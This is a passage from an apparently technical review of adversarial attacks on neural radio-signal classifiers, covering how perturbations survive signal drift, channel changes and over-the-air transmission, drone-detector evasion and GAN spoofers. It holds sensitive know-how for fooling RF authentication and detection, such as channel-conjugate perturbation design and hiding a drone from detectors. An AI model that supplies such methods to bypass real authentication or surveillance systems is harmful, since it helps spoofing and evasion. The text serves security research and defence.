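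The later recordings all fall within ten days, so the study compares two seasons without tracing the trend between them, and it could have missed a dip in October. The researchers also didn't test whether a new perturbation computed from the December packets would work better. It couldn't have worked much better, because the error rate that universal perturbations cause in these classifiers levels off at about 90%. As the perturbation's power rises, the classifier assigns every packet to one device, and the tenth of packets that come from that device still count as correct.

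### Other networks and other devices

A real attacker would rarely know the target's architecture. Ma and colleagues therefore built a smaller version of each network and tried every combination of surrogate and target, all on packets from 28 August. The table gives the percentage of packets misclassified.

| Attacker's surrogate | CNN | Small CNN | LSTM | Small LSTM | GRU | Small GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
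| CNN | 90.0 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 64.6 |
| Small CNN | 52.3 | 89.9 | 86.1 | 80.4 | 74.5 | 68.5 |
| LSTM | 68.4 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| Small LSTM | 78.5 | 49.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| GRU | 78.0 | 72.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Small GRU | 86.8 | 87.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The researchers attribute the differences to architecture, arguing that attacks transfer better between more similar networks. This explanation fits the recurrent networks but not the CNNs. The small CNN is the large one with two layers removed, yet attacks transferred between them only 52% to 57% of the time, while perturbations from the small GRU fooled both CNNs about 87% of the time. The recurrent networks may simply be easy to fool, as the low power needed against them suggests. The researchers don't report perturbation power for this comparison, so some surrogates may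 also have produced stronger perturbations than others.

They then trained new classifiers on ten other LoRa boards, recorded between 25 and 28 January 2023, and attacked them with perturbations from the original group. The success rate was not much lower than with the same devices. At −25 dB, the GRU misclassified more than 75% of packets even when the surrogate also had a different architecture. All ten new boards were the same make as half of the attacker's group, so the attacker had a good sample of the target's hardware.

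A final test combined these obstacles. The attacker had different devices, a different neural network and recordings from the previous August. The perturbation began only after the opening part of each packet, as it would if the attacker had to detect the transmission first. At −18 dB, a perturbation computed on the GRU caused the new CNN to misclassify 81.7% of packets (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%). Noise of the same power caused it to misclassify 0.4%, so almost all of the errors were due to the attack. The results were stable over the three test days, 29 to 31 January.

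This combined test is the closest in radio to an attack on a retrained classifier, because the target's training data were five months newer than the attacker's. But the target was trained on different devices, so the test doesn't show what happens when the same devices' fingerprints drift and the operator retrains on them. It does suggest that the perturbation relied little on the quirks of individual transmitters. Every classifier in the study received the same LoRa preamble, processed in the same way, which may have given them a shared weakness.

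Attacks on other radio tasks start out weaker, so their success rate has less room to fall as the recordings age. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) attacked modulation classification by computing a separate perturbation for each signal on two surrogates and applying it to a third network of the same general type. The undefended target was wrong on about 36% of signals when the perturbations had about 1% of the signal's power, and on about 21% when they had a tenth of that power. Both figures include any signals it would have got wrong anyway. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested universal perturbations on networks that recognise people or their activities from the way bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. The average success rate was about 45% for recognising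 activities, but for identifying people it was 0.4% on one data set and 5.5% on another.

### How much drift did the attack survive?

The signals probably didn't change much over time, since all three classifiers stayed above 92% accuracy without an attack. By contrast, accuracy on the LoRa and Wi-Fi recordings in *ADL-ID* (2023) dropped sharply when only five minutes separated the training and test signals, even though nobody had restarted the devices.

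The input format explains at least part of the difference. Ma and colleagues correct the carrier frequency offset, the hardware feature that changes most with temperature. They then convert each preamble into a spectrogram designed to be independent of the channel, the fastest-changing influence on the signal. They also kept the devices in place, which removed another source of change. They don't report whether anyone switched the radios off between September and December, which could matter because AlHazbi and colleagues found that restarts alone can make a fingerprint unusable.

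Under these conditions, the linear model predicts what the researchers found. The target's weights were fixed, and the high clean accuracy suggests that most packets stayed on the correct side of the boundary, in a region similar to the network's training data. So there was little reason for the attack to weaken. A classifier fed raw I/Q samples might have behaved quite differently, in either direction.

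Ma and colleagues' success rate includes ordinary errors, so a rise in those could hide a weakening attack, but the effect is too small to change the conclusion. If the CNN's clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92% while the reported success rate stayed at 83.8%, and packets already misclassified stayed wrong under attack, the share of correctly classified packets that the attack flipped would fall from 83.4% to 82.4%.

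How the perturbation reaches the classifier could matter more. It was added digitally, so it never had to pass through a channel that might itself have changed since August.

### Other radio studies

No other published radio study appears to vary the date of the attacker's data separately from the date of the test signals, though a few come close.

*Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) trained Wi-Fi fingerprint classifiers on four days of recordings and tested them on a fifth. A transmitter perturbs its own signal to stop an eavesdropper from recognising it, and computes the perturbation using the intended receiver's classifier as a surrogate for the eavesdropper's. As the perturbation grew stronger, the accuracy of an unprepared eavesdropper fell to 20%, so a surrogate trained on earlier days was still useful on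 a new one. But the perturbation was newly computed for the fifth day's signals, and the study has no same-day result for comparison. The attack transferred less well to an eavesdropper that classified spectrograms instead of raw samples and used a network unlike the receiver's, which kept an accuracy of about 80%.

*Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) found that the attacker's location strongly affects the attack, because a surrogate trained on signals received in one place may differ from a target trained on signals received in another. A target retrained after its channel has changed could likewise come to differ from an old surrogate, though the study did not test changes over time.

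Satellite data may offer the best opportunity for a second test. In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that authenticates Iridium satellites by comparing each message's fingerprint with a stored example. Knowing the system's parameters, they optimised a single interference signal on up to 100 messages and added it to other messages. It caused the system to reject half of the genuine messages at −40 to −30 dB, whereas ordinary noise needs about −2.7 dB. The signal worked across messages and transmitters, so an attacker could prepare it in advance. The data cover 40 days, but the paper doesn't report results by date. Optimising the signal on the first week's messages and testing it on each later week's would show whether it becomes less effective over time.

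## Does a changing radio channel defeat an attack sent over the air?

Whether a changing channel defeats the attack depends largely on the attacker's ability to get the transmit power right. In simulations, a perturbation designed for the wrong channel often has almost no effect. In the few tests with real radios, perturbations prepared in advance still worked over several metres. But in most of those tests, either the perturbation came from the same antenna as the legitimate signal or the researchers adjusted its power to suit the receiver.

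### What the channel does to a perturbation

Without delayed echoes, the over-the-air model from the first section becomes

$$y = H_{tr}\,x + n + H_{ar}\,d ,$$

where $x$ is the legitimate signal, $d$ the transmitted perturbation and $n$ noise, and the diagonal matrices $H_{tr}$ and $H_{ar}$ are the channels from the transmitter and from the attacker. Each channel simply multiplies every sample by a complex number $h=|h|e^{j\theta}$, which scales its amplitude by $|h|$ and turns its phase by $\theta$.

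The attacker chooses $d$, but the classifier responds to $H_{ar}d$. Take the linear classifier from the previous section, treat each I/Q pair as one complex number, and suppose the attacker transmits the most damaging perturbation of length $\xi$. If every sample meets the same $h$, the score changes by

$$-\xi\,\|w\|\,|h|\cos\theta$$

instead of $-\xi\|w\|$. A rotation of 60° halves the push, 90° cancels it and 180° reverses it. At 2.4 gigahertz, about 3 centimetres of extra path is enough for 90°. More power can make up for a small $|h|$ but not for a wrong phase.

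So the attacker has to predict $H_{ar}$, and a prediction doesn't stay valid for long. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* (Kim, Panchagatti et al., 2026) calculates that a person moving at 1.5 metres per second changes a 5-gigahertz Wi-Fi channel within about 20 milliseconds. Its attack system measures the channel from packets that the target device sends, which works because the path is the same in both directions. The attacker can't use this method against a monitoring station that only listens, because the station sends no packets.

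### Designing the perturbation for the channel

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated an attacker who knows the modulation classifier, its input and the exact channel. At low power, a perturbation designed without accounting for the channel had almost no effect.

To correct for the channel, it is better to multiply each sample of the perturbation by the complex conjugate of its channel gain than to divide by the gain. The perturbation is then $d \propto H_{ar}^{*}g$, where $g$ is the loss gradient. Each sample arrives as $|h|^2 g$, where $h$ is its gain, so it has the correct phase and most of the power goes where the channel is strong. Dividing by the gain restores the intended shape but wastes power. Suppose two samples have gains of 1 and 0.1, and the attacker wants to push both equally.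 Division makes the second sample ten times as large as the first, so about 99% of the power goes into the sample that the channel nearly wipes out. Multiplying by the conjugate pushes a linear score five times as far for the same transmit power. It also did clearly better in the simulations.

An attacker who knows only the statistics of the channel can simulate many random channels, compute a perturbation for each, and keep the direction the perturbations most have in common. This worked less well than knowing the exact channel. Knowing the channel also mattered more than knowing the signal, because a universal perturbation built from 40 earlier signals and exact channel knowledge outperformed the attacks that had only channel statistics.

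Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues also found that a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. To affect both, they had to design the perturbation for both receivers together. A receiver should be similarly protected if its surroundings have changed since the attacker measured the channel.

These simulations probably overstate the difficulty for the attacker. The notation suggests that each of a signal's 128 samples gets a new random gain. At a million samples per second, 128 samples last 0.13 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the 20 milliseconds above, so a real channel would hardly change in that time. Independent gains scramble the perturbation until it resembles noise, and an attacker who knows only the channel's statistics can't prevent that.

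### What a wrong distance costs

Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, asked what happens when the attacker misjudges the channel. They used RML2016.10a signals with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and a standard convolutional classifier, VT-CNN2, whose parameters the attacker knows. They modeled the attacker's channel first with Rayleigh fading (random gains caused by overlapping echoes), then added shadowing (slower random losses behind obstacles), and then path loss (weakening with distance).

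When the attacker knew the channel at each instant, the conjugate method remained effective under all three models, because the attacker could raise the power as needed. The attacker with only statistical knowledge assumed a distance of 10 (in units of a reference distance) and a path-loss exponent of 2.7, chosen to represent a city. With a perturbation no stronger than the noise, this attack failed when the true distance was 20 or 100, or when the true exponent was 4.

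The size of the error follows from the path-loss formula. With exponent $\gamma$ and distance $D$, a signal loses

$$10\,\gamma\log_{10} D \ \text{decibels},$$

which for $\gamma=2.7$ is 27 dB at distance 10, about 35 dB at 20 and 54 dB at 100. An attacker who has planned for distance 10 is therefore about 8 dB short at 20 and 27 dB short at 100, and would need 6.5 and 500 times the power. An exponent of 4 instead of 2.7 costs 13 dB at distance 10. The transmit powers that Sinha and Soysal report for a perturbation that should arrive as strong as the noise agree with the formula to within about 1 dB:

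| True distance | Path loss relative to distance 10 (formula) | Power used with exact channel knowledge | Power used when assuming distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27 dB | −24 dB | 4 dB |
| 4 | −11 dB | −7 dB | 4 dB |
| 10 | 0 dB | 4 dB | 4 dB |
| 64 | 22 dB | 26 dB | 4 dB |
| 100 | 27 dB | 30 dB | 4 dB |

If the receiver is closer than assumed, the attack succeeds, but the perturbation is stronger than necessary and easier to detect.

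Sinha and Soysal's conclusion that attacks are likely to fail without a precise estimate of the distance holds for an attacker with a fixed, minimal power. But an error of 8 dB requires misjudging the distance by a factor of two, and an attacker who can see the antenna will usually do better. The distance between two fixed antennas also doesn't change over time. Over months, new buildings or parked lorries are more likely to change the signal loss. The simulated shadowing has a spread parameter of 8. If that is a standard deviation in decibels, as is usual, shadowing alone weakens the signal by more than 8 dB, the loss from doubling the distance, about one time in six.

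The attacker's simplest response to a changing channel is to send a stronger perturbation than current conditions require. Raising the perturbation from −16 dB to −8 dB relative to the signal compensates for a doubling of the distance, but it also increases the perturbation's power from 2.5% to 16% of the signal's. A perturbation that strong is easier to notice and makes the message harder to decode.

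The attacker's other option is to optimise one perturbation, or train a generator of perturbations, over many simulated channels. Against a linear classifier, this can't overcome an unknown phase, since $\cos\theta$ averages to zero over all angles. An unknown phase gives deep networks less protection.

### Unknown timing and phase

A separate transmitter also can't align its perturbation with the signal to the exact sample. Flowers and colleagues call such time offsets a near certainty and found that they can greatly weaken a perturbation computed for a particular signal. An offset of eight samples, the length of one symbol, weakened the attack as much as any longer offset. Universal perturbations are weakened less, and an attacker can improve them by training over random time shifts.

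*Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) measured how much training over random shifts helps an attack. On recordings of unintended radio emissions, its attack succeeded 70% to 73% of the time at every shift. The gain is clearest in a parallel test on speech recordings, where the attacker knew the model. With the training, the attack succeeded about 30% to 37% of the time at any shift. Without it, the attack succeeded 35% of the time when perfectly aligned and less than 15% otherwise, so in this test the training added tolerance to shifts with almost no loss of success at perfect alignment. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) found that a slight shift neutralised an ordinary perturbation and used the same remedy.

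Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with phase in a similar way. While computing a universal perturbation $v$, they turned the training signals by random angles, and found this crucial for success over a real channel. There is a simple reason why it should help. If a classifier $f$ gives a signal the same label whatever its phase, then

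$$f\big(e^{j\theta}x + v\big) = f\big(x + e^{-j\theta}v\big),$$

so a perturbation that works on randomly turned signals also works when the channel turns the perturbation. Their modulation classifier came close to this condition, because they had trained it on randomly turned signals as well.

They then transmitted signals between two software-defined radios at distances of 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres), including one position without a line of sight. Over that range, the signal weakened by 11.8 dB, but the classifier's accuracy on perturbed signals changed by less than 1%. This doesn't contradict Sinha and Soysal, because one antenna sent both the signal and the perturbation, so $H_{ar}$ equalled $H_{tr}$ and the two signals weakened together.

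In a further test, a separate radio sent the perturbation without synchronisation, and the attack became only moderately weaker. However, a cable between the radios kept their clocks in step. Without it, a clock mismatch of one part in a million would have rotated the perturbation's phase through a full circle every 0.2 milliseconds.

### Hiding a drone from a radio detector

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic test of a perturbation sent from an independent transmitter. The detectors turn 8.5 milliseconds of radio signal into a spectrogram. An image object-detection network then draws a box around each drone's transmission and labels it with the drone's model. The attacker wants the detector to miss one model, the Mavic 2 Zoom, while still finding the others.

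The researchers computed a waveform of I/Q samples about half a millisecond long, which the attacker transmits in a loop. At each training step they shifted it by a random amount, added it to a recorded signal and passed the sum through the detector's own processing, so that they could follow the gradient from the detector's output back to the waveform. They limited its power to a tenth of the drone signal's power. For the tests over the air, they optimised the waveform jointly on surrogates of all five detector designs and then used it unchanged. The surrogates were trained on different recordings from the targets.

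The table gives the percentage of the target drone's signals that each detector missed, without and with the attack.

| Distance | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.7 → 100 | 1.0 → 100 | 0.7 → 71.5 | 0.4 → 100 | 3.9 → 90.3 |
| 5 m | 0.9 → 100 | 0.2 → 100 | 5.2 → 100 | 1.7 → 100 | 2.9 → 90.7 |
| 7 m | 3.0 → 100 | 1.3 → 99.5 | 9.6 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 | 7.6 → 87.5 |

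Under attack, the detectors missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals, compared with up to 14.7% without it.

The attack didn't weaken noticeably with distance, but the researchers had adjusted the transmit power so that the perturbation arrived as strong as in their digital tests. The experiment therefore shows that the waveform's shape remains effective after passing through a real channel, but not that an attacker without access to the detector could choose the right power. A signal loses about 7 dB between 3 and 7 metres even in free space. A transmitter carried by the drone would largely avoid this problem, because the perturbation and the drone's signal would weaken together.

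The detector's input format may also have helped the attack. The detector uses only the magnitude of the spectrogram, so a phase rotation matters only where the perturbation overlaps with another signal. A classifier that takes raw I/Q samples might be harder to fool this way.

It is also unclear how much of the effect was simple jamming. In the digital tests, random noise of the same power had almost no effect, but Gazit and colleagues report no such comparison over the air. The other drones chose their own channels, so jamming concentrated in the target's channel might also have left them visible. The tests took place in an office with idling drones, and the paper reports over-the-air results for only one model.

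### Other over-the-air tests

Some attackers can adapt as the channel changes. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues built a router that protects its users' privacy from devices that recognise people's activities from their effect on Wi-Fi signals. Activity recognition is a different task from modulation classification or fingerprinting. These devices estimate the channel from a known sequence at the start of each packet, which the router alters slightly. A small network computes each alteration from the latest channel measurements in 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds available.

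In a live test with software-defined radios, the perturbation at −4 dB relative to the known sequence more than halved the classifier's accuracy, while 99.7% of packets still arrived. At −2 dB, accuracy fell to chance. The router sends the perturbation with its own signal, so unequal path loss isn't a problem here either.

The same researchers compared this with perturbations that don't adapt, using recordings from places with and without a line of sight. Two such methods, prepared with a line of sight and tested without one, reduced the classifier to guessing only when the perturbation was more than 5 dB stronger than the sequence it altered. A fixed perturbation could still work after the environment changed, but only at a level that would seriously disrupt communication.

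An attacker can also avoid the alignment problem by replacing the legitimate signal. In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) estimate eight hardware flaws of a Bluetooth device from a captured signal and build them into a new message. This message does not have to line up with another signal, and a fingerprint classifier that tolerates changes in the genuine device's channel may also tolerate changes in the forgery's channel.

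When Albousayri and Hamdaoui fed forged signals directly into a classifier of 12 devices, it identified more than 97% of them as the intended device, although the attacker had used a different receiver and had no access to the classifier. Under the same conditions, small gradient-based perturbations did only a few percentage points better than guessing. They also transmitted forged signals by cable, across 1.5 metres with and without a metal obstacle, and across 7 metres in a room with many echoes. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 38 dB on the cable to between 9 and 13 dB at 7 metres. They describe the attack as highly effective, but it forges a whole signal, which is a different problem from disturbing a signal that someone else is sending.

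### Months at the input, milliseconds on the air

These results are compatible with the LoRa experiment, in which a perturbation from August still worked in December. An attack over the air has to meet two conditions. Some perturbation $v$ must fool the classifier when it reaches the input, and the attacker must transmit a $d$ for which

$$H_{ar}\,d \approx v .$$

The LoRa experiment tested only how long $v$ remains effective. That depends on the classifier and the signals, which may change little over months. But the right $d$ depends on the channel at the moment of transmission. An attacker could therefore keep the same $v$ for months and still have to recompute $d$ many times a second, unless $v$ tolerates unknown phases and time shifts as well as Sandler and colleagues' did.

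Ma and colleagues also bypassed the receiver's processing, because they added the perturbation to the finished spectrogram. A real receiver would process the sum of the two radio waves, and applying steps such as normalisation to the sum isn't the same as applying them to each wave and adding the results. Processing meant to cancel the legitimate transmitter's channel could also distort a perturbation that arrives through a different channel. This problem wouldn't arise if the transmitter perturbed its own signal, because both parts would share a channel.

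Testing both conditions at once would require transmitting an old perturbation over a link whose channel and signals have since changed. The drone experiment comes closest, because it reused one precomputed waveform at every distance, but Gazit and colleagues don't report how much time passed between computing the waveform and transmitting it.

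## What happens to a generative attack model when the signals it learned from change?

An attacker can train a neural network to produce attack signals instead of computing each one separately. Such a network reproduces the conditions in its training data, so it may stop working when those conditions change. Only one published radio experiment appears to test this. It simulated a spoofer, which is a transmitter that imitates another. When the spoofer moved after training, its success rate fell from 76% to as low as 56%. Retraining would have recovered nearly all of the loss at one new position and none of it at another.

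### Generator and discriminator

Most of these attack models are generative adversarial networks (GANs) or borrow from them. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an artificial signal $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a signal and estimates the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two, using one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big],$$

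where $p$ is the distribution of the real signals. The first term is high when real signals get high scores, and the second when artificial signals get low ones. Each training step for the discriminator raises the sum, and each step for the generator lowers it.

Suppose the generator stays fixed for a while and its signals have the distribution $p_g$. For any particular signal $x$, the best output of the discriminator is the value of $D$ that maximises $p(x)\log D + p_g(x)\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

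$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+p_g(x)} .$$

Where real signals are three times as common as artificial ones, the discriminator's best output is 0.75. The generator's next steps shift its signals towards such places. With $D^*$ in the objective, the sum equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between $p$ and $p_g$ that is zero only when they are identical. Ideally, the generator eventually reproduces $p$, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Wang, An and colleagues (2023) note in *Radio Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks with An Unrolled Design* that GANs have difficulty reaching this point in practice and tend to oscillate around a poorer solution.

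Attackers can use a generator in two ways. In an imitation attack, it produces a complete signal that the classifier should attribute to a legitimate transmitter, and the real signals in the objective are that transmitter's. In a perturbation attack, it produces a small signal to add to someone else's transmission, and the classifier's own loss guides the training:

$$\max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t,\,z}\big[L(\theta,\,x+G(z),\,y)\big].$$

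Here $\theta$ is fixed and the perturbation must stay within a budget. Generating the perturbation doesn't require a discriminator, though some designs add one to make the perturbation look like noise. An imitation copies the distribution of the real signals, so it becomes less accurate whenever that distribution changes, whereas a perturbation depends on the real signals mainly through the classifier's response to them.

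GAN research uses "non-stationary" to describe two kinds of change. The generator's distribution $p_g$ changes at every training step, even if the real signals stay the same, and stops changing when training ends. The distribution of real signals $p$ also drifts over time, so it becomes the time-dependent $P_t(x)$. This drift continues after training, for as long as the attacker uses the generator.

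### Why training can go round in circles

During training, the discriminator normally sees only the generator's latest output. Neural networks that learn one task after another tend to get worse at the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem* that each new version of the generator is a new task for the discriminator.

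A generator meant to imitate QPSK, which has four phases, might produce only the first. Producing only a few of the real kinds of signal is known as mode collapse. The discriminator learns to give the first phase a low score, and the generator shifts to the second. The discriminator then trains on artificial signals with the second phase and may lose what it learned about the first, so the generator can return to it. Liang and colleagues observed such a cycle on a toy data set of eight clusters arranged in a circle.

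They also measured the forgetting by saving sets of 70,000 artificial images at regular intervals while training a GAN on handwritten digits, then training one new discriminator on the sets in order. Each time the discriminator started a new set, its ability to recognise the previous one dropped sharply. They trained it to convergence on every set, which ordinary GAN training doesn't do, so the experiment probably exaggerates the forgetting.

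As a remedy, they added a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\psi_i-\psi_i^*)^2 .$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a parameter of the discriminator, $\psi_i^*$ is its value after the earlier tasks, $F_i$ is an estimate of its importance to those tasks, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. On the eight clusters, the score for quality and variety, averaged over ten runs, rose from 2.8 to 7.7, compared with about 7.9 for real data. Holding the parameters near a running average of their past values gave 7.3. The gains on photographs were smaller, especially for a GAN that already included a stabilising technique.

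Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that the two problems make each other worse. When the artificial examples are all close together, the discriminator can separate them from the real data without learning much about the real data, so it gives the generator little guidance on where to move them. In their toy experiment, the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the artificial examples from step 3,000 as real. A convolutional network trained on photographs of faces forgot less than a simpler network trained on digits.

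The real data never changed in these experiments. The results suggest that a radio attacker's choice of when to stop training affects which of a transmitter's signals the generator can imitate. Forgetting could also matter to a defender. *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) suggests that GAN training can produce a spoofing detector as well. But a discriminator trained only on the latest artificial signals may fail to recognise earlier ones.

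### When the real signals drift

Suppose one feature of a transmitter's signals, such as its frequency offset in suitable units, scatters around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over a year, the mean drifts evenly from 0 to 2. An attacker trains a generator on the whole year's recordings. The drift adds $2^2/12$ to the variance, the variance of a quantity spread evenly over an interval of width 2, so the pooled recordings have

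$$\text{mean } 1, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{0.5^2 + \tfrac{2^2}{12}} \approx 0.76 .$$

The transmitter's signals never followed this pooled distribution at any one time. Even in the middle of the year, when their mean was 1, their spread was only 0.5. Better GAN training wouldn't help, because a perfect generator would reproduce the pooled distribution exactly.

How much that matters depends on the classifier. Suppose it accepts every signal within 1.0 (two standard deviations) of the mean it learned, which lets through 95% of genuine signals. The table shows the percentage of artificial signals this classifier would accept from generators that perfectly reproduce their training data.

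| Generator's training data | Classifier trained at the start of the year | Classifier updated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 95 | 2 |
| Whole year | 50 | 50 |
| Last quarter | 7 | 92 |
| End of the year | 2 | 95 |

If the operator never updates the classifier, the oldest generator remains the best one. At the end of the year, the classifier accepts 95% of that generator's signals but only 2% of the genuine transmitter's. An attacker who retrained on the transmitter's latest signals would do as badly as the transmitter. Drift alone therefore doesn't make the old generator useless. It fails once the operator updates the classifier, and the attacker doesn't need new data until then.

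Pooling works poorly against either classifier. A sliding window, which keeps only recent recordings, does much better against the updated classifier. With the last quarter's data, the standard deviation is 0.52, close to the true value. But a shorter window contains fewer examples, and generators usually need many.

A generator updated only on new data loses its ability to produce the old signals. Replay addresses this by mixing old data with the new. In *Continual Learning in Generative Adversarial Nets*, Seff, Beatson and colleagues (2017) trained a generator on images of the digits 1 and 2, then only on 3. During the first pass through the new data, its 1s turned into thin 3s. An attacker who no longer has the old recordings can use the old generator to produce substitutes, but the amount of data to process grows quickly with replay. Twelve monthly updates, each covering all the months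 so far, would process 78 months' worth of data instead of 12.

Forgetting last year's signals does no harm to an attacker who wants to imitate today's, and replay by itself brings the generator back to the pooled distribution. Replay is useful if old conditions return, for example because a transmitter warms up every morning. The generator then also needs information about which conditions to reproduce.

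Conditioning provides that information. The generator and the discriminator both receive an extra input $c$ that describes the conditions, such as the state of the channel or the temperature. In the example, if $c$ is the current mean and $z$ a standard normal random number, the generator can learn

$$G(z,c) = c + 0.5\,z ,$$

which is correct all year. The attacker has to know $c$ at the time of the attack, and the formula may fail for values outside the training range. If no measurement is available, Seff and colleagues suggest using a label for each period. Such a label lets the generator reproduce past periods but contains no information about the next one.

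Seff and colleagues combined conditioning with a parameter penalty like Liang and colleagues', but applied the penalty to the generator. The generator learned the digits 0 and 1 together, then 2 to 6 one at a time, and could still produce all of them at the end. Without conditioning, it forgot its earlier training no matter how strong the penalty was. Their method adds new classes to a generator, which is easier than following one class as it drifts because each digit comes with its own label.

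Another approach is to model separately the parts of a signal that change at different speeds. Wang and colleagues write the received signal as

$$x(t) = \alpha(t)\,h\big(s(t)\big) + n(t),$$

where $s$ is the undistorted signal, $h$ the transmitter's distortion, $\alpha$ the fading and $n$ the noise. A GAN can't learn $\alpha$ and $h$ together, because many different pairs have the same product. They propose first training on signals recorded over a stable channel, which reveals $h$ and $n$, then freezing those parts and learning $\alpha$ from signals recorded while the channel changes. If only the fading later became different, an attacker could in principle retrain that part alone.

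Wang and colleagues present simulation results for simpler versions of the model, with either fading or transmitter distortion, but not for the two-stage version with both. The simpler versions were accurate, and one learned an average channel gain of 1.003 where the true value was 1. The training data included the changing channel, but they didn't test the generator on a channel whose statistics changed after training. Their purpose was to enlarge training sets, not to attack a classifier.

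### A spoofer that moves after training

In the simulation by Shi and colleagues, a legitimate transmitter at (0, 0) sends QPSK signals to a receiver at (10, 0). The receiver's classifier decides whether each signal came from that transmitter, and it wrongly accepts 7.9% of random signals from elsewhere. A spoofer at (0, 10) that records genuine signals and replays them succeeds only 36.2% of the time, because the replayed signal passes through additional channels and hardware.

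In the GAN attack, a spoofer runs the generator, and an accomplice device next to the target receiver runs the discriminator. The accomplice collects 500 genuine signals and 500 from the spoofer, which flags its own signals to provide the correct labels. For each signal, the accomplice sends back one bit indicating whether the discriminator classified it as genuine. Both networks therefore learn from signals that have passed through the channel, and the attacker doesn't need to know the modulation, hardware or channel in advance. Once the GAN was trained, the classifier accepted 76.2% of the spoofer's signals.

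They then moved the spoofer without retraining the generator. In a longer paper, *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020) repeated these results and also placed the spoofer at other positions from the start, apparently training a generator at each. Together, the two tests compare an attack that keeps its old generator after the spoofer moves with one whose generator is trained at the spoofer's current position. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

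| Spoofer's position | Generator trained at (0, 10) | Generator trained at this position |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | not reported | 98.6 |
| (0, 10) | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| (0, 11) | 65.2 | not reported |
| (0, 15) | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| (0, 20) | 56.2 | 54.6 |

At (0, 15), the old generator's success rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than a new one's, so almost all of the loss came from the generator being out of date. At (0, 20), the old generator did slightly better than the new one, though the difference is too small to mean much. There the spoofer was too far away for its limited power to make up for the weaker channel.

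After the first short move, from (0, 10) to (0, 11), the spoofer's success rate fell by 11 percentage points, although its average received power fell by only 0.4 dB. Weaker reception can hardly explain this. The generator may have adapted closely to its original channel, but Shi and colleagues report no margins of error, so some of the drop could be chance.

This test changed only the attacker's channel and kept the genuine signals and the classifier the same. Shi and colleagues expect similar results from moving the legitimate transmitter or the receiver, but this doesn't follow. Moving the transmitter would change the genuine signals too, and the operator might have to retrain the classifier. The old generator would then be imitating signals that the new classifier might no longer accept.

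Refreshing the generator would also be harder for a real attacker than the simulation suggests. Each time, the spoofer has to transmit marked signals within range of the target, and the accomplice has to be in a suitable place. In the simulation, the success rate varied between 60.6% and 97.8% as the accomplice moved from (10, 0.1) to positions up to (10, 10), with no steady decline as the distance grew. Albousayri and Hamdaoui's forged Bluetooth signals avoid this exchange, since refreshing one takes a new recording but no new GAN.

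### Generators of perturbations

Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, trained a generator to attack the modulation classifier from their channel experiments. The attacker knows the classifier, its training data and the channel's statistics, but not the channel's state at any moment. In each training step, the researchers passed the generated perturbations through randomly drawn channels that combined fading, shadowing and path loss. They used one discriminator to train the generator to make the received perturbations look like ordinary noise, and a second to make them resemble perturbations computed as if there were no channel.

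The trained generator produces a new perturbation for every transmission, so the receiver can't learn to recognise and remove a fixed one. It lowered the classifier's accuracy as much as other attacks that used only channel statistics, with about half the received power (3 dB less). But the channel varied only within one known distribution, and the paper reports no test in which that distribution changed after training. A generator trained for one typical distance could fail at longer ones, as the statistics-based attack did in the same researchers' channel experiments.

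More recent work on other data leaves the same gap. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) attacked time-series classifiers with a generator that produces a perturbation for each series in one pass. They trained it against a frozen classifier on three standard data sets, none of them radio. The best generator for each combination of data set and classifier architecture changed between 18.5% and 97.3% of the classifier's answers. They did not change the data sets or the classifiers after training.

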